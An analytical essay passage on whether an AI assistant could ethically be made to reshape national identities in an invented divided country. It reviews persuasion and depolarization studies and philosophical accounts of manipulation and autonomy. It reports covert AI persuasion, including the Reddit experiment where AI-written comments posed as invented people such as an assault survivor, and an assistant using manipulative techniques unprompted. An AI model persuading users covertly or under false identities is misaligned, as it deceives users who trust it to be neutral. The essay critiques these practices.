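The identity experiment suggests that one dedicated conversation reduces the tendency to see the other group as separate by 0.2 to 0.3 SD. The results of Velez and colleagues suggest how much of that effect might remain in everyday use. The fractions below are their estimates for hidden persuasion divided by their estimate for the open conversation.

| Who counts | Share of the effect that survives | Expected shift (SD) |
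|---|---|---|
| All users, including those the message never reaches | about a tenth | 0.02–0.03 |
| Users the message reaches | about a fifth | 0.04–0.06 |
| Users the message reaches who also had an opening for it in the past day | about two-fifths | 0.08–0.12 |

The second row is probably the best guide. Chances to mention the nation come up more often than chances to mention basic income, particularly after an attack, so the message would reach most users. The third row comes from an unplanned analysis and applies to the invented country only if the message reaches people almost every day. A more persuasive model might raise that figure by half, to nearly 0.2.

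A reasonable range is therefore 0.02 to 0.2 SD, with 0.05 as a single guess. Suppose half of the 7 million majority adults now think of the minority as a separate people. By the conversion Lowe uses, a shift of 0.05 SD would lower that share to 47.5%, or 175,000 fewer people. Across the full range, the reduction would be 70,000 to 700,000 people.

These figures describe how people sort each other into groups. There is no good reason to expect a measurable change in hostile behavior, since the inclusive conversations didn't detectably increase even a small act of help. The charity experiment shows that AI can affect behavior when it argues for a specific act, so an assistant that urged people not to join a revenge attack might achieve more than one that talked about "us", but that would be a different proposal from reshaping identities.

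The range also assumes that minority users and people who identify strongly with their group respond roughly as the average White American in the experiment did. Their response could instead be negative if they feel that their group's distinctiveness is threatened.

The three ways of complying would produce different results. The hidden experiment most resembles the undisclosed version. Disclosure might weaken the effect, since Velez and colleagues cite research in which people who suspected a chatbot of bias were harder to persuade. Users who opt in could have a full conversation about identity and shift by 0.2 or 0.3 SD, at least for a while. But if only one adult in twenty opted in, the population average would shift by no more than 0.015 SD.

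### What daily use might add

Over the eight weeks, participants in the hidden-persuasion group had an average of only two or three conversations that mentioned basic income. In the last week of September 2026, about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues. At that rate, a user who starts ten conversations a day would have about 210 a year in which the assistant could easily mention the nation. No experiment has tested close to that much exposure on any subject.

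Repeated conversations could shift a person's identity more than a single one. Suppose a person has one conversation about identity each month, each conversation shifts her by 0.25 SD, and 40% of the total shift survives until the next. The total shift would level off at about 0.42 SD, within the range Blouin and Mukand found for Rwandan radio.

This assumes that each conversation adds its full effect, and the available evidence is against it. In Holliday and colleagues' experiments on political dislike, boosters added little. In the basic-income experiment, the third of users whose habits offered the most openings for persuasion had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. The weekly surveys also showed no sign of a growing effect. *Talk2AI* (2026), a collection of persuasive conversations that 770 Italian adults had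 with AI in four waves, should help researchers study repetition, but four waves are far from daily use.

Daily use could also shift identities in ways that these experiments were not designed to detect. Someone who reads "our country's two communities" or "our people" hundreds of times may start using the phrase without considering any argument for it. People also use assistants to write things that others will read or hear. A teacher might read the assistant's account of the country's founding to thirty pupils, and a guest might hear the wedding speech without having used the assistant. Jeboda and colleagues cite research suggesting that people believe something more firmly after saying it to others, so the teacher may be affected too.

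Irritation could build up in the same way. In the basic-income experiment, a few mentions over eight weeks made users slightly less willing to keep the assistant. After a few hundred mentions of national unity, the users who cared most about their own group might have switched to an assistant made by their own side. A survey of the remaining users would then seem to show the country growing closer together, even if no one's identity had changed.

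## Comparing methods that leave identities alone

A government can try to reduce hostility between groups without changing its citizens' sense of who they are. It could correct what they believe about the other group, or rank the angriest posts about that group lower in their feeds. If these methods do about as much good as reshaping identities, the more intrusive method is hard to justify.

### Correcting false beliefs about the other side

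People often overestimate how extreme their political opponents are. Talking with an opponent could correct the mistake, but many people actively avoid such conversations. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could stand in for the opponent. Its five preregistered studies had 3,960 American participants, all Democrats or Republicans.

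The researchers first measured how badly people wanted to avoid the conversation. They had 608 people choose repeatedly between talking about immigration for three minutes with someone from the other party and thinking about their own death for a period of time. They adjusted that period until each person found the two options about equally unpleasant. On average, this took 9.65 minutes of thinking about death when the opponent was a live human and 5.06 minutes when a chatbot played the opponent.

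In the second study, 500 people guessed how a typical opponent would answer six questions about environmentally friendly shopping. Democrats' guesses about Republicans were off by about 1.5 standard deviations, which made the average Republican, a mild supporter, look like an opponent. Republicans' guesses about Democrats were off by only 0.24. Everyone then spent ten minutes questioning a chatbot instructed to answer as a typical member of the other party. Afterward, their guesses were more accurate, and they rated the other party 4.3 points warmer out of 100.

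That study had no comparison group, but the third did. Democrats who talked to a "Republican" chatbot rated their warmth toward Republicans at 29 out of 100. Those who chatted with a bot about cats and dogs, or played Space Invaders, rated it at 17. So the difference did not come merely from having a pleasant chat with a machine.

The fourth study measured behavior. After five minutes with a chatbot, 1,069 people chose between talking to a real opponent for three minutes and thinking about death for three minutes, and then had to do what they chose. Of those who had talked to the stand-in, 67% chose the real conversation, compared with 61% of those who had talked about cats and dogs.

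The last study tested whether the warmth lasted. Among 1,104 Democrats, five minutes with the stand-in raised warmth by almost 10 points (d = 0.46). A week later the difference was 1 point (d = 0.05), too small to distinguish from zero. An analysis better suited to the skewed ratings suggests that about a fifth of the effect survived. Pooling this follow-up with one from the third study showed a small remaining effect (d = 0.12), mostly among the more extreme half of partisans, whom a peace program most needs to reach. But the pooled analysis was exploratory, and the preregistered test found no significant difference by extremity.

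The chatbots also gave more extreme answers than the people they represented, by about 0.6 standard deviations in each party. Democrats still learned from the "Republican" bot because their own guesses were further off than its answers. Republicans also became more accurate, even though their average guess had started closer to the truth than the "Democratic" bot's answers. This may be because individual Republicans had erred in both directions, which the average hid. But someone who already understands the other side well could end up with a less accurate view of that side after using such a bot.

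The method seems to work more by informing people than by being nice to them. Lira Luttges and colleagues had a language model rate all 4,012 conversations, and the stand-ins differed from the cats-and-dogs bots most in how much they contradicted stereotypes. Conversations between people may work differently. In Santoro and Broockman's *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, strangers from opposing parties warmed to each other a great deal after describing their perfect day, but not after discussing their disagreements. The warmth from the perfect-day conversations was gone within three months.

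In the invented country, a user who asks about the attack on the market might believe that 40% of the minority approves of it. If a good survey puts the figure at 8%, the assistant can give that figure and name the survey without taking a view on whether the country is one people or two. This works only when people overestimate the other group's support for violence. If the true figure were 40% and the user had guessed 8%, an honest correction would make things worse. Where people fear the authorities, as in Rwanda, they may also hide their approval of violence from surveyors.

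### Letting an absent group speak

One way to avoid caricature is to have the chatbot speak from a record of what real people said. *GroupEnvoy* (Hata, Chujo and colleagues, 2026) did this with three Chinese students in Japan, who wrote about themselves, discussed how to handle conflicts in an international dormitory and agreed on a plan. The researchers put all of this into the instructions of a chatbot, also called GroupEnvoy, which then represented the three in discussions among Japanese students. It had to say when it was inferring a view the Chinese students had not expressed, and it was not allowed to agree with proposals that contradicted theirs.

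Nine Japanese students discussed the same problem with GroupEnvoy, while eight read the material as a document. Both groups improved on most measures, including their attitudes toward Chinese students. Anxiety about meeting Chinese students fell by 1.17 points on a seven-point scale among those who used the chatbot and by 0.34 among those who read the document, but with only 17 people the difference was not statistically significant. On this evidence, a government could use printed material instead of a chatbot.

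Some participants also stopped trying to imagine the Chinese students' point of view because they assumed GroupEnvoy would do it for them. Readers of the document talked more about wanting to meet Chinese students.

GroupEnvoy's best feature is that the people it represents can check it. Two of the three Chinese students reviewed its 30 replies. One judged 29 of them to be things they had said or would agree with, and the other judged 28. The mistakes included mixing up the students' life stories. No one can run this check on a bot that plays "a typical member of the minority". But three students can't represent 3 million people, and in the invented country, choosing the speakers would cause a political fight.

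Hata and colleagues also cite a study much closer to the invented case. In Afghanistan, Sahab and colleagues had an AI facilitator guide live discussions between members of different ethnic groups, and found less prejudice and anxiety afterward. The contact between group members may have mattered more than the facilitator.

### Finding statements both sides accept

Groups can also work toward agreement on a particular question, such as who should police the market, while staying as separate as they like. In 2024, Google DeepMind researchers presented the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It drafts statements that people with different opinions might all endorse. Tessler, Evans and colleagues explain how it works in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026).

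Each member of a small group writes a short opinion. One language model drafts possible group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The system counts the predicted rankings as votes and shows the group the winning statements. Members rank these themselves and criticize the favorite, and the system produces a revised version in the same way. A round takes about 15 minutes.

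Participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators. More than 56% preferred the machine's, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). Groups were also less divided on the question afterward. When the machine revised a statement, it gave critics from the minority side more weight than their numbers warranted.

When one group outnumbers the other, the rule for counting votes can change which statement wins. Suppose seven majority and three minority citizens rate two statements about policing on a 10-point scale. The seven give the first statement 9 and the three give it 2, while everyone gives the second 6. The first wins on total points (69 to 60) and also wins a ranked vote, because seven people prefer it. A rule based only on the least satisfied person's rating would choose the second. Experiments with an earlier version of the system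 included both a rule that added up everyone's satisfaction and one that used only the least satisfied person's.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports an objection to making agreement the goal. The critic Volpe argues that optimizing for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself, and that Habermas did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. People may also not want to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a survey of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI ran parts of it, though they had not seen what such a system produces.

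Participants also have to keep reading and writing, which limits how many will join. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies human attention as the bottleneck and explores having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. That might produce good policy, but it would do little to reduce hostility between two groups if neither had to listen to the other.

A group can become less divided without becoming less hostile. Two communities can agree on where the police should stand and still hate each other. Their agreement may be enough to prevent the next attack, and it doesn't require anyone to feel differently about anyone else.

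### Changing what people see

Social media platforms already decide which posts people see first, so they could show less hostility. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested this on X with 1,256 American partisans before the 2024 election. A browser extension reordered each person's feed, so the researchers did not need the company's help. A language model scored political posts on eight features, including dislike of the other party, support for violence and distrust of others, and a post with at least four counted as hostile.

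After a week in which the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, people rated the other party 2.1 points warmer on a 100-point scale. In a parallel experiment that added hostile posts, ratings fell by 2.5 points. About 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience. The researchers did not test whether the changes lasted after the feeds returned to normal.

A much larger trial found a similar but smaller effect. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) compared five new ranking methods with the usual feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. On average, the new methods reduced an index of partisan dislike by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's ratings of the two parties by 1.5 points. Of the two methods that worked best, one added news from a balanced set of sources, and the other promoted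 constructive posts and demoted toxic ones.

The trial found no effect on support for partisan violence or on empathy for the other side, and people reported slightly worse experiences online. But the effect it did find was still there after months of treatment, while the warmth from a single conversation is mostly gone in a week. Stray and colleagues think the effect would grow if a platform changed everyone's feed, because people who write posts would adapt to the new ranking, which is plausible but untested.

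In the invented country, this method could bury complaints as well as hatred. A minority citizen might write that the police ignored the attack, that the majority's leaders encouraged it, and that nobody should trust either. She could get a high score for hostility even if she is right.

### Arguing the other side's case

A more demanding method is to have people defend the view they oppose. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity*, turned this into a game with 203 American students. Some students debated issues such as abortion in an anonymous chat, and others wrote essays about them. The researchers randomly assigned each student to argue their own side or the opposite one. Other students then judged who had argued best and who was only pretending to hold the view they defended. Those who seemed both persuasive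 and sincere earned a bonus.

Arguing the opposite side made students feel warmer toward people who disagreed with them. About two weeks later, this effect was still detectable among the debaters but had faded among the essay writers. The debaters' effect on animosity is among the longest-lasting of any method here, but the comparison between debating and writing is weak. The researchers ran the essays after the debates, shortly after the 2024 election, and only 13 students who had written for the opposite side answered the follow-up.

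The students' own opinions also moved. On a five-point scale, those who debated for the opposite side shifted toward it by 0.61 points, and 0.50 points of that shift remained at the follow-up. Essay writers shifted by 0.91 points, of which 0.73 remained. So an exercise that leaves a person's group membership alone can still change her opinion on abortion, and that opinion may matter more to her than her feelings about her opponents.

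An AI system could act as the debating partner, but debating it may not bring the same benefit. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) had 527 Americans argue either for or against their own view, most of them with a chatbot that took the other side. Arguing against one's own view with the chatbot reduced dislike of the other party no more than writing an essay alone did. A collaborative tone helped. People who defended their own view against the chatbot warmed to their opponents more at first, but their support for democratic norms fell compared with people who wrote an essay for their own side. Only 58 people wrote essays, so these comparisons are rough.

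It would also be a strange thing to ask of someone whose brother was in the market last night.

### When people are afraid for good reason

All of these methods assume that conflict comes from what people think of each other. If groups fight mainly because they threaten each other's safety or livelihood, as Sherif's theory suggests, giving people new identities or correcting their beliefs may not address the main cause.

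Researchers can't ethically make people fear for their lives, so *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) used a simulation. The simulation put 25 characters in a virtual town, divided them into two arbitrary groups and had a language model decide what each did over three simulated days. Some characters were repeatedly given the belief that the other group threatened their safety and resources, some that it threatened their values and traditions, some both and some neither.

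Threats to safety and resources raised the rate of hostile acts about twice as much as threats to values (coefficients of 0.33 and 0.16). When both were present, the threat to values added almost nothing. Alone, a threat to values increased hostility almost entirely by making characters favor their own group. Characters committed fewer hostile acts in the hour after peaceful contact between the groups, even if they still felt threatened.

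The subjects, however, were language models that learned about conflict from human writing, so the simulation may reveal more about how people describe violence than about why they commit it. The researchers chose Mistral models partly because more familiar ones suppress hostility. The simulation compared two kinds of threat, but every character belonged to a group throughout, so it could not show what would happen if the division between groups weakened.

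Still, the result agrees with common sense about the invented country. A shopkeeper who expects a second attack needs police at the market more than a better opinion of her neighbors. Only the government can provide the police, but an assistant can tell her which streets are open, whether the police have made arrests and whether the rumor of another attack is false. It must not tell her she is safe when she isn't.

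### Effect, durability, intrusion and reversibility

The trials measured different things, so the table gives only a rough comparison.

| Method | Effect at first | What lasted | What it changes in people's lives | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot standing in for an opponent | Warmth up by 0.46 SD | About 0.05 SD after a week | Beliefs about the other side | Feelings mostly return by themselves |
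| GroupEnvoy | No clear advantage over a document | Not tested | Beliefs about the other side | Unknown |
| Habermas Machine | Groups less divided on an issue | Unclear | Opinions on that issue | People can reject the statement |
| Reordered feeds | Warmth up by 2.1 points in a week | Gap down by 1.5 points over six months of use | What people see, often without their noticing | The platform can restore the old feed at once |
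| Debating for the other side | Warmer feelings and changed opinions | Both detectable after about two weeks | People's own convictions | No one can switch an opinion back |

None of these methods clearly has a large effect, but neither does reshaping identities. An everyday assistant was estimated to shift how people sort each other into groups by about 0.05 standard deviations. Reordering feeds had a smaller effect, 0.027, but that figure comes from six months of real use and measures dislike itself. The megastudy of 25 treatments offers a fairer comparison because it tested both approaches on similar people. In that study, correcting exaggerated beliefs reduced support for violence, the outcome that matters most here, more than appealing to American identity did.

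The longer a method's effects last, the harder they are to undo if the program was a mistake. The warmth from a stand-in chatbot fades, so it does little lasting good or harm. Correcting false beliefs is an exception to this tradeoff, because nobody has a good reason to want a false belief back.

Reordering feeds is the easiest method to stop and the hardest for users to notice. It may intrude less than an argument about who "we" are, but users can respond to an argument more easily than to a change in their feed.

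### Whether they change identities more slowly

Leaving identities alone may be harder than it sounds. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 American partisans discussed an issue of their choice with a chatbot. The chatbot presented itself as a member of their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them. The comparison group talked to a chatbot that presented itself as a member of their own party and agreed with them.

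When people met a member of the other party who agreed with them, the gap in their warmth toward the two parties narrowed by 5.3 points, mostly because they liked the other party more. When they met a member of their own party who disagreed with them, it narrowed by 3.1 points, mostly because they liked their own party less. The only effect that remained at least a month later was that people who had met the dissenting member of their own party still saw a wider gap between their own position and their party's. This gap was 3.9 points wider, compared with 5.4 at first.

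So the only lasting change was in how people saw their own group. In the feed trial, too, people became cooler toward their own party and warmer toward the other. Neither result shows that the party became less central to anyone's sense of self, since a person can disagree with her party about tariffs and remain devoted to it. But if an assistant repeatedly showed her such disagreements, her attachment might well weaken.

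There is also reason in principle to expect identities to change somewhat, since their meaning depends partly on how a group compares itself with others. If members of the majority see themselves as the people who must guard against a violent minority, learning that only 8% of the minority approves of the attack changes what it means to belong to the majority, even if the assistant never mentions identity.

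Correcting a belief still differs from reshaping an identity. The assistant has finished once it has given the right figure and answered any questions, and the user decides what the figure means for her identity. An instruction to strengthen national identity has no such stopping point, because no survey can establish how much a person ought to feel like a citizen. Corrections also leave the minority free to complain, provided the assistant just as readily corrects a majority user who believes that landlords treat everyone alike.

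The company should therefore first try giving people accurate information, both about the other group and about immediate dangers. Before reshaping identities, it would need evidence that doing so further reduces hostility among people who already have that information. No trial described here provides that evidence.

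## Testing for manipulation and loss of autonomy

Suppose a trial showed that stressing the shared nation reduces hostility even among people who already have accurate information. The company could still be wrong to do it, because a way of changing people can wrong them even when the results are good. Critics would probably call the plan manipulative. But philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and which of the undisclosed, opt-out and opt-in versions count as manipulative depends on whose account is used.

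### What makes an influence manipulative

The common view that manipulation bypasses a person's reason is too narrow. Subliminal advertising would fit this view if it worked as people imagine, since viewers would buy a drink without having thought about it. But few everyday tactics are like this, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out. Someone who gives in to a guilt trip, for example, has still thought about what to do. Counting every non-rational influence as manipulation is too broad, because it would include dressing up for a job interview.

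Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, they apply this definition to online systems that covertly exploit weaknesses in how people make decisions. It fits misdirection and loaded wording well, but fits nagging and peer pressure poorly because they are hard to miss. Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, but a teenager who nags for a new phone isn't hiding their intention either.

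Others treat manipulation as a kind of trickery. In Robert Noggle's early version of this view, a manipulator tries to give someone a faulty belief, desire or emotion, or to fix their attention on something that matters little to the choice they face, so a person can manipulate without saying anything false. Claudia Mills adds that a manipulator offers bad reasons disguised as good ones, and cares only whether they work. Nagging is a problem for this view too, since it doesn't have to involve a trick.

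Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition covers more cases. He counts an influence as manipulation if it works by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness in the target. This includes the nagging teenager, who relies on her parents getting tired. But the definition doesn't explain what deceiving people and wearing them down have in common, and some philosophers now doubt that any single definition will fit every case.

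These accounts mostly assume that a manipulator has intentions, which an assistant may not have. The model that Akbulut and colleagues tested, for example, sometimes used manipulative techniques without being instructed to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Klenk would still call this manipulation if it came from not caring whether the method shows people real reasons. On a related view, designers are at fault if they didn't take enough care. A company that asked its assistant to promote unity and never read the replies couldn't excuse itself by saying it meant no harm.

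### The three versions compared

| Account | Undisclosed | Disclosed with opt-out | Opt-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | Partly, since few users stop to think about a word like "we" | Partly, for the same reason | Much less, since users thought about it when they signed up |
| Hidden influence | Yes | No, if users can easily find out | No |
| Trickery | Yes, since users think the answers are impartial | Only if the answers mislead | Only if the answers mislead |
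| Playing on a weakness | Yes, if it exploits fear after an attack | Yes, if it also relies on people ignoring their settings | Only if it exploits fear after an attack |

The undisclosed version does badly on every account, even if everything the assistant writes is true. A user who asks what to make of last night's attack expects the best answer the assistant can give, but he gets one chosen partly to make him feel closer to the nation, and he has no way of knowing that.

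If the company announced the opt-out version only in a press release, many users would be as unaware of the change as in the undisclosed version. A short notice in the conversations themselves would reach nearly everyone affected.

The company should also measure how much the default setting affects participation. Suppose 80% of users leave the change switched on, but only 30% choose it when the assistant offers "on" and "off" and preselects neither. In a country with 10 million adult users, about 5 million people would be taking part only because they hadn't touched a setting, and it would be hard to claim that they had agreed.

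The opt-in version does best on these tests. A person who signs up to feel closer to her neighbors is a bit like someone who sets her watch five minutes fast to avoid being late. The trick may work on her, but she chose it. She has not agreed to be misled about anything else, though. If the assistant leaves a massacre out of its account of the country's founding, it has tricked her as much as it would trick someone who never signed up.

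A deeper objection to all three versions is that recategorization works by redirecting the bias people have toward their own group, which looks like exploiting a weakness. The best reply is that fellow citizens have good reasons to look out for each other, since they pay for the same hospitals and live under the same courts. An assistant that mentions these shared institutions is pointing out one of those reasons.

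But suppose the company's tests show that "fellow believers" reduces hostility more than "fellow citizens", as one might expect from Siegel and Badaan's Twitter experiment, and it switches to "fellow believers". It is now choosing reasons by their effects, which is what Mills objects to. One way to check for manipulation is to ask whether the assistant could tell users the government's actual reason: "The government asked us to stress what citizens share because it hopes fewer people will be killed." Many users would think that a good reason. If the plan would stop working once they heard it, the plan is probably manipulative.

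Manipulation can still be justified. Most philosophers would allow an interrogator to manipulate a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Many would add that the interrogator should use an honest method if one would work, so showing that a plan to reshape group identities is manipulative strengthens the case for trying accurate information first. Whether averting a war could justify overriding people's consent depends partly on who has the authority to decide.

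### The Reddit experiment

AI has been used for covert persuasion on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. From November 2024 to March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments there from dozens of accounts without telling anyone. *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) reports that the researchers checked the comments before posting them. The accounts used invented identities, including a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counselor, and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

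The accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 "deltas", which users award to someone who has changed their view, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. Dataconomy reported that personalized comments succeeded 18% of the time and that the three AI approaches did three to six times as well as human commenters.

Those figures are hard to reconcile. The totals give a success rate of under 8%, but if 18% is six times the human rate, even the weakest approach should have reached about 9%. The rates presumably exclude some comments. Human commenters also choose which posts to answer, so the comparison with them is rough.

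The researchers' summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), cites warnings that malicious actors could use AI to manipulate public opinion. The team apologized for breaking the forum's rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. The moderators, whose statement Willison quotes, replied that there was no need to experiment on people who hadn't consented. The university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit made legal demands, and the team abandoned the study.

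The case is useful because the forum's users had asked for people to argue with them. The comments gave arguments, and everyone knew that commenters were trying to change minds. But the users didn't know that they were arguing with software, or that the people it described didn't exist. A survivor's account of assault carries weight because she has lived through it. If she is invented, her story gives readers a bad reason that looks like a good one, which is trickery in Mills's sense.

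Agreeing to be persuaded doesn't mean agreeing to every method. In the invented country, the assistant would wrong even users who had opted in if it posed as a member of their own group. Posing this way might make its appeals more effective, since Gómez and colleagues found that such appeals work better when they come from a person's own group.

Dataconomy also reported that no one on the forum flagged the accounts as suspicious during the experiment. The company therefore couldn't take a lack of complaints as evidence that users knew what was happening.

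### Whether it matters where a value came from

After two years with the undisclosed assistant, the woman who has built her life around the minority's language and festivals might care less about the festivals and more about the nation. When a friend tells her what the company did, she might say she is glad. She could still run her own life, but she might have lost some autonomy, the ability to live by values that are her own. A person can lack autonomy in one part of life and have it elsewhere, like a smoker who can't give up cigarettes but otherwise makes his own decisions.

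The philosopher Harry Frankfurt holds that a person is responsible for acting on a desire, however she came to have it, if she is wholeheartedly behind it and it fits with the rest of her psychology. This view has some appeal, because nobody chooses their first values, and most people would resent being told that their love of their country isn't really theirs because a teacher gave it to them.

The influence that changed a person's values may also have changed how she judges them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes this as a standard objection to theories that rely on a person's endorsement. Asking whether she also approves of her approval doesn't solve the problem, since the same influence could have changed that judgment too. A successful program would leave people glad that it had changed them, so their gladness can't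 show that the program was acceptable.

Historical accounts of autonomy deal with this by looking at how a person came to have the value. John Christman's version, which Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes, has three conditions:

- The person did not resist the development of the desire when attending to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it.
- Her lack of resistance did not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection.
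- Her self-reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Christman (1993) later accepted that the account should cover values and character traits as well as desires. It has to cover values and traits to apply to group identity.

In the undisclosed version, the woman never had a chance to attend to the process, so Christman's test depends on whether she would have resisted if she had. Asking her now wouldn't help, because the assistant has already affected her. The best evidence would come from asking people like her before the assistant has affected them. If 70% of the minority's strong identifiers say they would object, most of the changes in that group probably fail the test, however happy people are afterward. The survey would be imperfect, since people often predict their own reactions badly, but it would be far cheaper than running the program.

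Alfred Mele uses a more extreme example to argue that responsibility depends partly on how a person came to have her values. In *Moral Responsibility* (2025), he imagines an exceptionally kind person who has worked hard to become that way. Overnight and without her consent, someone gives her the values of a ruthless killer, and the next morning she acts on them. She may fully endorse what she does, but it is hard to hold her responsible for it.

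Mele sets out four conditions that together mean a person isn't responsible for an action:

- For years, her values ruled out even wanting to act in this way.
- She was responsible for having those values.
- Recent manipulation, to which she did not consent and for which she isn't responsible, suddenly and radically changed them.
- Any ability she has to hold back comes only from the new values, or those values leave her unable to hold back.

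The assistant would do nothing so drastic. Any shift from everyday use would probably be small and gradual, so users would remain responsible for what they did. But this doesn't make the influence acceptable, since Mele describes one way of losing responsibility and doesn't claim that slower influences are harmless.

Some philosophers think he is wrong even about the extreme cases. *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation, and Blame* argues that how people acquire their values is largely irrelevant to whether they are responsible for acting on them. But it also accepts that the manipulator in such cases wrongs the person, which is what matters for judging the company. The woman may be fully responsible for how she treats her neighbors and still have a complaint against whoever changed her without asking.

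### Legitimate value change

Nora Ammann, an AI safety researcher, asks more directly which value changes are acceptable. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, she argues that people's values can change and that AI systems are increasingly able to change them. She concludes that these systems should neither cause illegitimate value change nor prevent legitimate value change. Legitimacy here depends on how the change comes about, not on which values result. She tentatively proposes that it depends on how far the person directs the process and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it.

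Ammann explains this with three people who come to love jazz. The first finds it boring but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts until he comes to love it. He could have stopped at any point. The second joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. The third starts with no opinion, but a recommendation algorithm keeps showing them jazz videos, and within weeks they are obsessed. Ammann considers the first change largely legitimate and the second largely illegitimate. The third falls in between, because the algorithm exposes people to new things but is mainly there to make money and can encourage compulsive use.

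The opt-in version is closest to the case of the man at the concerts. A citizen who feels uneasy about his dislike of the minority may suspect that he is missing something, and could use the assistant to find out. The opt-out version is more like the recommender with a visible off switch. Unlike the cult, the undisclosed version uses no drugs or threats, but it is worse than the recommender in one way. People using the recommender can at least see which videos they are watching, while citizens who don't know about the assistant's influence can't change its direction.

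Ammann accepts that her account would rule out some good changes, because she fears that abandoning legitimacy would risk something much worse. In a discussion of her proposal, she said it would be illegitimate to press a button that magically made everyone in the world peaceful, unless the button somehow worked through a process that was legitimate for each person.

A commenter objected that some changes might be acceptable even though they are illegitimate by Ammann's standard. He imagined a hanging bridge that a person can't stop halfway across without risking injury. If someone would endorse crossing it now, and would still endorse it if he knew much more, being unable to stop midway seems a poor reason to forbid it. Ammann acknowledged that the objection had merit but doubted that each person has a single better-informed version, or that anyone could know what that version would accept.

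The objection is a good one, but it gives the government only limited help. The person on the bridge normally decides to step onto it, so his case supports letting people commit themselves to a change, perhaps by choosing a version of the assistant that they can't switch off for a month. It doesn't support changing people who *would* have agreed but whom nobody asked. Guessing what someone would want is the best anyone can do when there is no way to ask, as when a patient is unconscious. But the company can ask every user on screen by tomorrow. If it chooses not to, the most likely reason is that it expects many people to refuse.

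The concern about preventing legitimate changes is also a reason for the company not to make the assistant refuse all discussion of national identity. Refusing would be easy and might look neutral, but it would fail the citizen who wants help getting over his dislike of his neighbors.

### Schools and anthems do it too

Defenders of the plan can reply that someone is always shaping people's identities. Schools choose which battles to teach, newspapers write about "our" troops, and crowds sing the anthem before football matches. The assistant can't avoid shaping identities either, because it has to call the people in the market something. Defenders can therefore ask why it would be wrong for the company to choose the words that seem most likely to keep the peace.

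The fact that some influence is unavoidable doesn't excuse every deliberate use of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point against a similar defense of "nudges", small changes in how someone presents a choice, using the example of a crowded subway car. The passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle one of them to bump a rival for a job out of the door as it closes.

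The comparison with schools still shows that an influence isn't manipulative just because it shapes identity, or every history lesson would be manipulative. But not all older methods were acceptable. Ohio's legislature followed its ordinary process when it banned the teaching of German, and the ban still treated German Americans badly.

Schools also mostly teach children, who have to get their first values from somewhere. Michael McKenna, a philosopher whom Mele discusses, thinks a child's first values are a matter of luck, so how she acquired them doesn't affect whether she is responsible for her earliest actions. Mele isn't convinced. He imagines manipulators giving a kind little boy a rascal's values overnight, and thinks it would be unfair to blame the boy for being unkind the next morning. Either way, changing the values of an adult who has spent decades forming them needs more justification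 than helping a child form her first ones.

Some of what AI adds differs from existing media only in degree. Like a radio station, an assistant can repeat a message indefinitely, and like Radio Rwanda, it can reach millions of people from a single source. The number of competing sources depends more on the country and its market than on the technology. These differences could still matter a great deal if they occur together. In the invented country, a mistake in the assistant's instructions would reach most citizens at once.

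Tailoring a message to each person may also matter less than people fear. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that AI-written arguments against people's existing views changed minds, but did not find that tailoring the messages to people's traits and beliefs made them much more persuasive than a single generic message. In the Reddit experiment, personalized comments did best, but generic ones also matched or beat most human commenters.

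Because an AI assistant's conversations are private, its influence comes closer to being a new kind of persuasion. Everyone who buys a newspaper sees the same page, so a minority reader can object to what majority readers are being told. Nobody outside the company sees what the assistant tells its millions of users. It could tell the majority that the nation is theirs and the minority that the nation has room for everyone, and neither group would find out. Political canvassers can also tell each household something different, but covering a country takes thousands of them, and some would reveal what they had been told to say.

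A clearer difference in kind is that users trust the assistant to be neutral. A user who wants help with a wedding speech expects the assistant to work for him, as a translator would. If a translator softened his words because the government had asked her to, she would betray him even if the softer words did some good. Human advisers can betray people in this way too, but anthems, schools and newspapers aren't presented as anyone's personal helper.

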